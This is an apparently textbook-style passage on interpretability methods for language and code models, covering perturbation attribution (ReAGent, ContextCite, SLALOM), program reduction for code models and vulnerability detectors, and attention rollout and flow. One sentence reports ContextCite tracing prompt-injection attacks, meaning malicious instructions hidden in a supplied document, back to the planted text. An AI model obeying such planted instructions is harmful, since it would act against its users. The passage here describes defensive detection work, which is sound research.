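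ReAGent, which Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, built for models that generate text, takes its replacements from RoBERTa, a BERT-style model that fills in masked words. Each step picks 30% of the tokens at random, replaces them with RoBERTa's suggestions, and measures the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the token that the model originally predicted. Every replaced token then gains

$$u=\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$$

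and every other token loses the same amount. A single step can't tell the replaced tokens apart, but over many random choices the important ones gain more often. The loop ends when the target stays among the model's top three predictions even after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. A softmax finally makes all the scores positive, so ReAGent cannot show that "cabinets" counts against "is".

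Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, on six decoders with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. After averaging over models or tasks, ReAGent had the best faithfulness score in 17 of 18 comparisons. RoBERTa's realistic replacements may not be the reason, though. When Zhao and Shan used random words from the vocabulary instead, one of their two measures improved on all six models and the other gave mixed results. The measure that improved was the change in the model's predictions after damaging the highest-scoring tokens. The main benefit of realistic replacements was speed, since they needed 110 to 360 steps on average, compared with 3,100 to 4,900 for random words.

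A fluent replacement can also hide the effect that a user is looking for. If RoBERTa replaced "key" with "door", the phrase would still need "is", and the probability of "is" would hardly change. This would correctly show that the model doesn't need this particular noun, but not whether the model relies on the noun being singular.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the gap. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

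$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_w B_i(w)\,P(r\mid p_{i\to w})}$$

where $p_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ at that position and $B_i(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. A decoder predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't supply $B_i$ directly. Bayes' rule gives it from quantities that the decoder does supply:

$$B_i(w)\propto P(w\mid p_{<i})\;P(p_{>i}\mid p_{<i},w)$$

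To replace "key", this method multiplies the probability of each candidate word after "the" by the probability that "to the cabinets" follows that candidate. This gives candidates such as "door" and "keys" more weight than "banana". The weighting is close to what Lundberg and Lee's definition requires when one word is missing from the input.

A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with another token in that place. In one prompt, Llama-3.2-1B had to answer a question about a text labelled "Passage". The label's second token, "age", had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence" in its place. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the whole label to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. It gave the same answer when they replaced only "age", making the label "Passentence".

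A score near zero is easier to misread. The sum in the denominator includes the actual token $p_i$, so it is at least $B_i(p_i)P(r\mid p)$, and therefore

$$A_i\le-\log B_i(p_i)$$

If the rest of the prompt makes a word 90% certain, its score cannot exceed 0.11, however much the model relies on it. The method therefore measures what a word adds beyond the information in the other words. Shilpika and colleagues find that tokens with scores near zero are usually easy to guess from context.

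The calculation has no settings to tune, but it takes a lot of computation because it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 50-token prompt requires about 2.5 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable candidates. They report that their score performed about as well as or better than five other methods in most comparisons on six models. But they used only seven prompts, which is too few to establish a ranking.

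### Scoring sentences instead of words

Many users of language models supply documents along with a question and want to know which passages led to the answer. Leave-one-out is slow for long documents because each sentence needs its own run. In one dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, the articles averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get by with 32 runs. Their method keeps or removes each sentence with equal probability, records the probability $P_m$ of the original answer for each shortened context $z_m$, and fits

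$$\min_{\phi_0,\phi}\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\log\frac{P_m}{1-P_m}-\phi_0-\sum_i\phi_i z_{m,i}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\phi_i|$$

The logarithm stretches probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, over the whole number line, where a linear model fits them more naturally. The last term, the lasso penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes a small number of runs enough. If only $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k\log d$, and a typical answer depended on only a few sentences.

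In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and removing both had nearly the same effect as the sum of removing each one separately. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite's scores matched or beat those from attention weights, gradient norms and leave-one-out. ContextCite also helped find malicious instructions hidden in a document. With Llama-3-8B, it ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On two sets of about twenty attacks against a smaller model, it did so 85% to 90% of the time.

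ContextCite, which *AttriBoT* (2024) describes as an approximation to leave-one-out, approximates it only when sentences act independently. ContextCite measures a sentence's effect when about half of the others are missing, so when sentences interact, its weights are closer to an average over contexts, like the −2.5 for "not". *AttriBoT* speeds up leave-one-out in several ways, such as replacing the large model with a smaller one, though smaller substitutes give less faithful scores.

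Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as the units. Their method still matched or beat the alternatives, but its weights predicted the effect of random deletions less accurately than with sentences. An answer may depend on many words at once, and words depend on each other more than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits the same kind of linear model to tokens. For code, methods such as program reduction and FeatureSHAP use units suited to programs.

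Removing a whole sentence can change the meaning of the ones that remain. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence changes "he" from Charlie to John. And if several sentences contain the same fact, the answer changes only when all of them are removed, which a linear model can't express. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few of the runs and checking whether the fitted weights predict their results. The same check would work for LIME and SHAP.

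### Can an additive model describe a transformer?

LIME, SHAP and ContextCite all explain a model by adding up weights. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that this form is wrong for transformers in principle. Their proof uses a text that repeats one word $k$ times, in a transformer without position vectors. Every copy has the same value vector $v$ and gets the same attention weight, $1/k$, so the attention output is

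$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac1k\,v=v$$

regardless of $k$. The residual stream is the same at every copy too, so the next layer receives identical vectors, and the argument repeats through any number of layers. The model must therefore give "perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect" the same score. An additive model in which "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 gives them 1.5 and 4.5. The only additive models that escape the contradiction are constant or depend on the first word alone.

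Real transformers have information about position, and many also use a special start token. Either one breaks the proof. With a start token, for instance, the attention weight on that token is $1/(1+ck)$ for some constant $c$, which falls as the number of repetitions $k$ grows, so later layers can recover $k$ from it. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward block would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than it could store answers for. This reply is not convincing, because the block doesn't need a separate answer for each text. An additive score is the average weight times the number of words, so a block that receives both quantities only has to approximate a multiplication.

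Their experiments are better evidence. They generated texts from a vocabulary of ten words with known weights, labelled them by an additive rule, and trained standard models, including BERT and GPT-2, on them. As they repeated "perfect" more times, the transformers' output stayed almost constant, while a simple fully connected network followed the additive rule fairly well. SHAP gave "perfect" too much credit in short texts and too little in long ones, as we would expect if it divides a nearly fixed total among the copies. However, this is a severe test, because texts that repeat a single word were rare in the training data.

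The proof also concerns a single set of weights for all texts, whereas LIME and SHAP fit new weights to each text, using only shortened versions of that text. A transformer that is far from additive in general can still be close to additive on those versions, as in the Antarctica example. Shapley values remain correct averages even when the model isn't additive, but then they don't predict the effects of individual deletions.

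Additive scores may be good enough for finding the important words, but they are less reliable for predicting what happens when several words disappear. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. Their method had about 70% less squared error than the next best, while LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation were about equal to one another. But in a test on film reviews that considered only how the explanations ranked the words, SHAP tied with their method on average and beat it on GPT-2.

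### SLALOM

The method that Leemann and colleagues propose, SLALOM, replaces the sum with a weighted average, as in an attention head. Each token gets a value $v_i$, which is the score it would have alone, and an importance $s_i$, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

$$F(t)=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Repeating a word now leaves the score unchanged, as the proof requires. If a model followed this formula exactly, $2m-1$ runs would determine all the scores for $m$ different tokens. Running the model on each token alone would give the values, and pairing each token with a reference token would give the importances. Real models follow the formula only roughly, and this shortcut is numerically unstable, so the method fits the scores to thousands of samples instead. With 5,000 samples, the faster version took 2 seconds per text, LIME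 took 4 and SHAP took 12. Gradient and relevance methods took about 0.02 seconds or less.

SLALOM cannot represent "not good" either. The single words fix the values at −1 for "not" and +2 for "good", and a weighted average of the two always lies between them, so it cannot reach −2. One word can weaken another's effect but not reverse it. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

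They also combine the two scores into one, $v_i e^{s_i}$, for ranking words. Their own derivation gives a different result. The effect of slightly reducing a token's presence is proportional to

$$\alpha_i\left(v_i-F(t)\right)$$

and the published score leaves out $F(t)$. The omission can change the sign. In a review that scores +3, a word with a value of +1 pulls the average down, so the full expression makes it negative while the shortened one makes it positive.

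### One number for all routes

Like leave-one-out, all of these methods rerun the whole network, so their scores combine the effects of every route from a word to the output without showing which routes contributed. Deleting a word also moves every later word one position earlier, and the score includes any effect of that shift.

Interactions are just as hard to locate. The −3 that "not" and "good" produce together could come from an attention head at the position of "good" that attends to "not", or from a feed-forward block that receives information about both words. Both kinds of network can give the same outputs, so deleting more words would not distinguish them.

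## Shrinking programs and grouping code to explain code models

Deleting a single token from source code, such as a bracket, usually leaves a program that doesn't parse, whereas a sentence with a word missing is usually still readable. The change in a model's output then reflects both the lost token and the broken syntax, and some code models can't process broken programs at all.

Code also differs from prose in other ways. A variable's name may occur many times, often far apart, so deleting one occurrence can change little because the others remain. Many tokens are brackets, semicolons or indentation, and scoring each one separately tells a programmer very little. But software tools can run or analyse a program to check what it does. If someone shortens a program that contains a memory error, a tool can often determine whether the error is still there, whereas there is no equivalent check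 for a shortened film review.

Researchers have therefore built methods for code that shrink a whole program or score units larger than a token. The shrinking methods come from software testing rather than image models.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging shortens an input while preserving some property of it. Zeller and Hildebrandt developed it to find the part of a long bug report that made the Mozilla web browser fail. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied it to models of code, with the model's prediction as the property to preserve. Their tool, SIVAND, works as follows:

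1. Split the program into $n$ parts, starting with two.
2. Run the model on each part alone. If a part gets the original prediction, continue with that part and go back to $n=2$.
3. Otherwise, run the model on the program with each part removed in turn. If one of these versions gets the original prediction, continue with it.
4. If nothing works, double the number of parts. Stop when each part is a single token and none can go.

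The final program $p_r$ is 1-minimal. It gets the same prediction as the original program $p_o$, but loses it if any single token $t$ disappears:

$$M(p_r)=M(p_o),\qquad M(p_r\setminus t)\neq M(p_o)\ \text{ for every } t\in p_r$$

Some models accept only valid programs, and for these SIVAND also rejects every version that doesn't parse. A token can therefore remain in the shrunken program merely because the grammar requires it.

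One example uses Code2Vec, a neural network that predicts the name of a Java method from its contents. It correctly named this method `onCreate`:

```java
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState){
  super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
  setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

Neither half of this text can parse, because the brace that opens the body and the brace that closes it are in different halves. Smaller deletions succeed. The smallest unit in this run was a character instead of a token, so names could shrink too. These are some of the versions that kept the prediction, in order:

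| Version | Probability of `onCreate` |
|---|---|
| `void onCreate(Bundle savceState) { super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 100% |
| `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte); View(s); }` | 98% |
| `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` | 46% |
| `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` | 86% |
| `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 79% |

The model has to predict the method name in the header from the rest of the code. A programmer might recognise the method from `setContentView`, which belongs to Android apps, or from `super`, which shows that the method extends one in a parent class. The model predicted the name without either, using only a call to another method named `onCreate`. The probability could fall to 46% as the program shrank because SIVAND checks only that the top prediction stays the same.

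Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour tested four models, including a six-layer transformer that finds misused variables in Python functions. SIVAND had to keep every variable name in these functions because each was a possible answer. On average, it removed 89% of the other tokens for the transformer and 94% for a recurrent network on the same task. For Code2Vec and Code2Seq, two similar models that predict method names, it removed slightly over 60% of the tokens. Programs could be shrunk about as much when the model's original prediction was wrong as when it was correct.

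The reduced programs also showed that two models can find the same bug from different evidence. One function passed the variable `mtime` to a call that should have received `name`. The recurrent network's reduced program mainly kept the faulty call, while the transformer's kept a later line that assigns `mtime`. That line is a clue because the code uses `mtime` before reaching it.

For each Code2Vec prediction, SIVAND tried an average of about 351 shortened versions of the program. Only 37 parsed, and 34 of those kept the prediction. Far more versions failed because they did not parse than because the prediction changed.

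### Removing whole branches of the syntax tree

In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) avoid invalid versions with a tool called Perses. It turns the program into a tree that represents nesting, such as a statement inside a loop inside a method. It then removes whole branches, but only where the grammar allows it and the model's prediction stays the same. Since one removal can make another possible, Perses goes over the tree repeatedly until it can remove no more branches.

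On 350 Java methods, using Code2Vec and Code2Seq, Perses removed 20% more tokens on average than delta debugging and took 70% fewer steps. It removed about 30% more tokens for methods of around 100 lines, but only about 5% more for methods with rare names. On the long methods, Perses took 8 minutes and delta debugging took 17. These times exclude loading the model, which Perses did again at every step, so the practical saving was smaller.

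The study also tested whether the surviving tokens mattered in the original programs. It listed the tokens that appeared in at least half of the reduced programs for a given method name, then renamed variables in the full programs. With Code2Seq and Perses, renaming a listed variable changed the prediction 38% of the time, compared with 14% for variables in general. With Code2Vec, the figures were 18% and 11%. So the reduced programs point to names that the models use, but renaming a listed variable usually left the prediction unchanged.

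### One prediction, several minimal programs

A program can have more than one minimal version, and which one a tool finds depends on how it searches. Code2Vec correctly named one method `main`. When Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour removed branches of the syntax tree, they ended with `void f(String args) {}`, which suggests that the model relied on the argument. When they removed single characters, the result kept a call to `Main` in the body but not the name `args`. Either clue was enough for the prediction, so neither result fully explains it. The smallest possible version wouldn't fully explain it either, and finding that version would take a number of tests that grows exponentially with the program's length.

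According to *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021), the code that SIVAND keeps is typically sufficient for a prediction but not necessary. In one example, a graph neural network predicted the name `addItem` for a method that adds an item to a list and then logs a message. The model made the same prediction when given only the line `log("Add item;");`, but removing that line from the full method hardly changed the model's probabilities.

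They therefore look for the smallest part of a program that is both sufficient and necessary. In this example it is `mItems.add();`, the call that adds the item. They applied the method to four models, including CodeBERT, a transformer trained on code. The part they found never exceeded fifteen tokens and was often a single variable name. Integrated Gradients and SHAP frequently gave higher scores to other tokens. Neither method was designed to guarantee a sufficient and necessary explanation, so this counts against them only if we accept that an explanation must be both.

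As in deletion tests, these fragments may be unlike anything in the model's training data. To check whether this affected their results, Wang and colleagues retrained the models with extra programs that resembled the fragments, and almost always found the same key part as before. This is reassuring, although retraining also changes the model the method is supposed to explain.

### Does the smallest program still contain the bug?

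Program reduction is especially useful for vulnerability detectors, which label a function as vulnerable or healthy. A detector can be accurate without responding to vulnerabilities, because the vulnerable functions in a dataset may differ from the healthy ones in ways unrelated to the vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86% on the BigVul dataset and 62% on Devign, but only 11% on DiverseVul.

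Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, used delta debugging to look for such shortcuts. They took each function that a model had correctly labelled vulnerable and shrank it for as long as the label held. Every version had to compile and to contain either the original bug or no bug at all. They then checked whether the smallest version still had the bug, mainly with Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it. This gives a stricter form of recall, which they call signal-aware recall:

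$$\text{Recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{SAR}=\frac{TP'}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of vulnerable functions that the model labels correctly, $FN$ is the number that it misses, and $TP'$ is the number of correctly labeled vulnerable functions whose smallest version still has the bug. The tests covered a convolutional, a recurrent and a graph network, but no transformer. The table lists the results in that order.

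| Dataset | Recall (%) | Signal-aware recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI: 475,000 synthetic functions with and without buffer overflows | 95.4, 95.9, 99.7 | 58.4, 59.6, 62.7 |
| Juliet: 118,000 synthetic functions, several types of bug | 99.9, 98.6, 99.9 | 77.0, 76.0, 76.8 |
| GitHub: 6,728 functions from real projects | 54.9, 61.8, 69.8 | 46.2, 52.4, 60.8 |

In one failure, a Juliet function copied eleven characters into a space for ten. The convolutional network still labelled the function vulnerable after shrinking had removed the copying and left only an empty loop.

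On s-bAbI, nearly four in ten correct labels failed the check, compared with about one in seven on the GitHub functions. But 12% to 13% of the GitHub functions could not be shrunk. For the convolutional network, this was always because they didn't compile in the test environment. A function that can't be shrunk still contains its bug, so it counts as passing the check.

A failed check shows that the model calls some healthy code vulnerable. It doesn't prove that the bug played no part in the original verdict, because the bug and the shortcut could each have been enough to produce it. Suneja and colleagues' measure can therefore err in either direction. They treat it as an upper bound because an even smaller version might have lost the bug, but a different search could also have ended with a version that kept it.

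They also found that adding code could reverse a prediction. A graph network with an F1 score of 99% correctly flagged a short program that wrote past the end of an array, but changed its prediction when they added the harmless line `a = 43;` after the faulty one. This is a problem for delta debugging, which works best if adding code never removes the prediction being explained. Otherwise, it may keep irrelevant code because removing that code happens to change the prediction.

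Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested more directly whether detectors need the bug. They edited programs to remove the bug but keep most of the code. Across five detectors, including the transformer LineVul, an average of 84% of these edits left the verdict at "vulnerable". Edits that kept the bug changed the verdict only about 2% of the time. These results are stronger evidence that the detectors relied on something other than the bugs, because the edited programs were still complete, which makes unfamiliar input a less likely explanation than it is for reduced programs.

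Reduced programs can also serve as training data. Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, shrank the training programs, labelled the valid versions with Infer and added them to the training set. For the graph network on s-bAbI, signal-aware recall rose to about 96% of ordinary recall. The largest improvement on any dataset was 4.8-fold, but on real projects the ratio improved by only 13%. The gains are partly due to the new training data teaching the models to label shrunken programs, which the test also uses. They also suggest that some of the earlier failures happened because the models lacked experience with such programs.

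### Grouping tokens into larger units

A search can also start with no tokens and add them. The greedy method in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) repeatedly adds the token that most increases the probability of the model's output, until the chosen tokens are enough to produce it. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to code and sorts the chosen tokens into categories such as loops, conditionals and punctuation. Totals over thousands of predictions then show which categories a model generally relies on. A small Python model, codeparrot-small, relied on indentation and punctuation much more often than on conditional logic.

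They first fine-tuned this model on inputs with half of the tokens missing, so that partial programs would resemble its training data. The results therefore describe the fine-tuned model, which may use the context differently from the original.

FeatureSHAP groups the tokens before it scores them. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, designed it for models that write code from a description or write a summary of existing code. It has three steps:

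1. A splitter divides the input into units. For a description, GPT-4.1-mini marks out meaningful phrases without changing the wording. For Python code, a parser makes one unit of the function's header and one of each top-level statement.
2. A modifier deletes different combinations of units and runs the model on what remains.
3. A comparator measures how similar each new output is to the original one.

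If $M(x)$ is the original output and $x_S$ is the input with only the units in $S$, the target is

$$F(S)=\mathrm{sim}\left(M(x),M(x_S)\right)$$

and each unit's score is its Shapley value. For generated code, the similarity measure is CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax trees and the flow of data between variables. For summaries it is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context. The method needs only the model's output text, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal probabilities. But text similarity is an imperfect target. Two programs can do the same thing and still get a low CodeBLEU score.

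Grouping greatly reduces the computation needed. If the splitter turns an input of 200 tokens into 8 units, the number of combinations falls from $2^{200}$ to 256. Even so, Vitale and colleagues excluded inputs with more than 12 units from their tests because they required too much computation.

The tests covered three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-nano. Each test inserted an irrelevant unit into the input and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. A good method should give the inserted unit a score near zero, out of a total of one. When the unit was a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, its average score was between 0.010 and 0.049, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 under random scoring.

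A harder version of the test inserted a unit from another input in the same dataset. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted unit average scores of 0.009 to 0.035. GPT-5-mini, asked to judge each unit's importance from the input and output, averaged 0.014 to 0.031. FeatureSHAP had the lower average in five of eight comparisons. Its median score was zero in all eight, so it usually scored the unit at zero but sometimes gave it a sizeable score.

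These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The tests included only cases where adding the unit left the output unchanged, so leave-one-out would always give that unit a score of exactly zero and pass perfectly with far fewer runs. The tests also don't show whether FeatureSHAP divides credit correctly among the units that do matter.

In a survey, 37 people, mostly graduate students, rated six FeatureSHAP explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for usefulness and for whether the highlighted parts seemed the most important. Vitale and colleagues call the second rating faithfulness, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it measures plausibility, since the participants could not see what the model had used.

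The choice of units also limits what an explanation can show. If a function's body is one long loop, the code splitter produces just two units, the header and the loop. FeatureSHAP could then report that the loop mattered, but not which line inside it mattered.

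## Combining attention weights across layers

Deleting tokens shows how the output depends on the input, but not how information moved inside the model. Attention weights seem to show this movement directly. The model already computes them, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, and they are positive and sum to one, like shares of credit. Many researchers have therefore displayed them as a heat map over the text and treated the darkest words as the reason for a prediction.

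### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the outputs of models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most were recurrent networks with a single attention layer. In these models, an encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. The output depends on the weighted average $\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$. If the weights $\alpha_t$ explain the output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

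The weights often failed both tests. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Depending on the dataset, the average correlation was 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and frequently found some that changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. When the patient had diabetes, a few words usually indicated it, and moving attention off those words changed the output.

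Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank by importance the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks whose last attention layer weighs whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the class, partly because documents often repeat their evidence.

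They also removed items one after another until the model's predicted class changed. Ranking the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often required fewer removals than ranking them by the weights. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

Both studies found that much of the problem comes from context mixing. A recurrent encoder spreads information about each word over many positions, so a large weight on the vector at "waste" doesn't necessarily mean that the word "waste" mattered. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients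 did, or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and picked new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so a search can adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. The search's success is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Even if another set of weights fits the prediction, the original set could still be one valid explanation among several.

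They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that weighted all positions equally. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so attention contributed almost nothing there, and the dispute can't be settled on those datasets.
- **Random seeds.** They retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For diabetes records without the diagnosis, they varied so much that the large differences found by the earlier search looked less remarkable.
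- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to copy the original's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible.
- **Guiding a simpler network.** They gave fixed attention weights to a small network that sees each word without its context, and measured how well it classified.

The adversary succeeded to a considerable degree. On all four remaining datasets it matched the original's F1 score while its weights differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, on a scale where 0.69 is the maximum. But most of these weights were poor guides for the small network, as its F1 scores show:

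| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

(The adversary did well on anemia partly because its weights there stayed closer to the original ones.)

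This shows that trained attention weights pick out words that help to predict the label, even for a different network. It is weaker evidence about the original model, because a word can help to predict the label even if that model did not rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. They confirm that alternative weights exist for some tasks and say this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation.

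None of these experiments tested a transformer with many layers of self-attention. Such transformers mix information across words more than the tested models do, but mostly through attention, so the weights describing that mixing are available at every layer. Researchers can use these weights to try to trace a high-layer vector back to the input words.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this, both using only attention weights. They first average the weights of all the heads in a layer into one matrix $W$, in which row $i$ shows how position $i$ divides its attention. Then they account for the residual stream. If we ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward block, a layer adds the attention output to what each position already holds:

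$$x^{l}=x^{l-1}+W x^{l-1}=(I+W)\,x^{l-1}$$

Halving this matrix makes each row sum to one again:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout treats each entry of $A$ as the proportion of information that passes along one connection. The proportion that passes along a whole route is the product of its entries, and a token's score is the sum over all routes. Matrix multiplication does both at once:

$$\text{Rollout}=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

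Take a two-layer encoder that reads "not good", with "not" in the first row and column. Suppose the averaged attention weights are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the residual stream gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores for the final vector at "good" are in the bottom row of $A_2A_1$:

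$$\begin{aligned}\text{not:}\quad&0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.3=0.36\\ \text{good:}\quad&0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.7=0.64\end{aligned}$$

In the last layer, the raw weight from "good" to "not" is 0.2. Rollout raises the score to 0.36 because the vector at "good" already contains information from "not" after layer 1.

The result depends heavily on how rollout treats the residual stream. Multiplying $W_2W_1$ without adding the identity matrix would give 0.64 to "not" and 0.36 to "good", reversing the ranking. The weight of one half is an assumption, since the architecture doesn't require an attention block to contribute as much as the stream it adds to. Rollout also assumes that every value vector matters equally. Methods that weight attention by the value vectors try to correct this.

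Averaging the heads hides their differences. To study one head in layer $l$, Abnar and Zuidema multiply that head's matrix by the rollout of all the layers below, where the heads are still averaged. They don't follow a single head through several layers, because the layers in between combine the heads' outputs.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as a capacity, the most that a connection can carry. It computes the maximum amount that could flow from a high-layer position down to a given input token within these capacities, with nothing lost on the way. This is the maximum-flow problem, for which standard algorithms exist.

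A route can carry only as much as its narrowest connection. In the example, the flow from the final vector at "good" is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{to not:}\quad&\min(0.1,0.9)+\min(0.9,0.3)=0.4\\ \text{to good:}\quad&\min(0.1,0.1)+\min(0.9,0.7)=0.8\end{aligned}$$

These values are solutions to two separate problems, so they needn't add up to one. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.33 and 0.67, close to rollout's 0.36 and 0.64. In deeper networks, several routes can share a connection, and adding up their minimums would then exceed its capacity, so the method needs a flow algorithm instead.

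Rollout reduces the scores of long routes much more than flow does. If every connection on a twelve-layer route has a weight of 0.5, rollout gives that route about 0.0002, while flow allows it up to 0.5. Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow spreads its scores over a set of important tokens, while rollout concentrates them on fewer. The flow that reaches a word can't exceed the total weight that all positions give it in the first layer, however strong the later connections are. The 0.8 for "good" equals this limit, since the entries in its column of $A_1$ are 0.1 and 0.7.

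Flow is much slower than rollout. For $n$ tokens and $d$ layers, Abnar and Zuidema give running times of order $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, so doubling the length of a text makes rollout take about 4 times as long and flow about 16 times as long.

### How well the combined weights match other scores

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on 2,000 sentences from the verb-number task, using the same encoder and word-replacement scores as in their test of raw attention. The encoder got 96% of verbs right. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with the replacement scores was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Flow reached 0.70 by the third layer, where rollout was at 0.51.

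This is a large improvement over raw attention in the last layer. However, raw attention in the first of the six layers scored 0.69, so on this task a user could do almost as well by looking at that layer alone. The improvement was also smaller when the methods were compared with gradients, where the last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

The agreement nearly disappeared on another task, sentiment classification. For 100 sentences and a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained on this task, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The success on verb number may therefore not carry over to other tasks. The low correlations don't prove that rollout was wrong, though, because gradients may be wrong too.

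Results on individual examples were also mixed. For a sentence about an "article" on large "systems", the model chose the right verb, but both methods gave fairly high scores to both the subject, "article", and the misleading noun, "systems". Abnar and Zuidema also had BERT fill in the pronoun in "Mary convinced John of ___ love", and only the flow scores pointed to the person who matched BERT's choice.

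### Why decoders favour the first token

The tests above used encoders. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder, both methods would be biased toward early tokens, because more positions can attend to them than to later ones. They recommended correcting for this bias before applying either method.

The bias builds up from layer to layer. Suppose a twelve-layer decoder processes "the key to the cabinets" and every head divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. Rollout for the last position still gives 91% to the first "the", 7% to "key" and 0.2% to "cabinets". The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there, while every other position passes part of its share to earlier ones at each layer.

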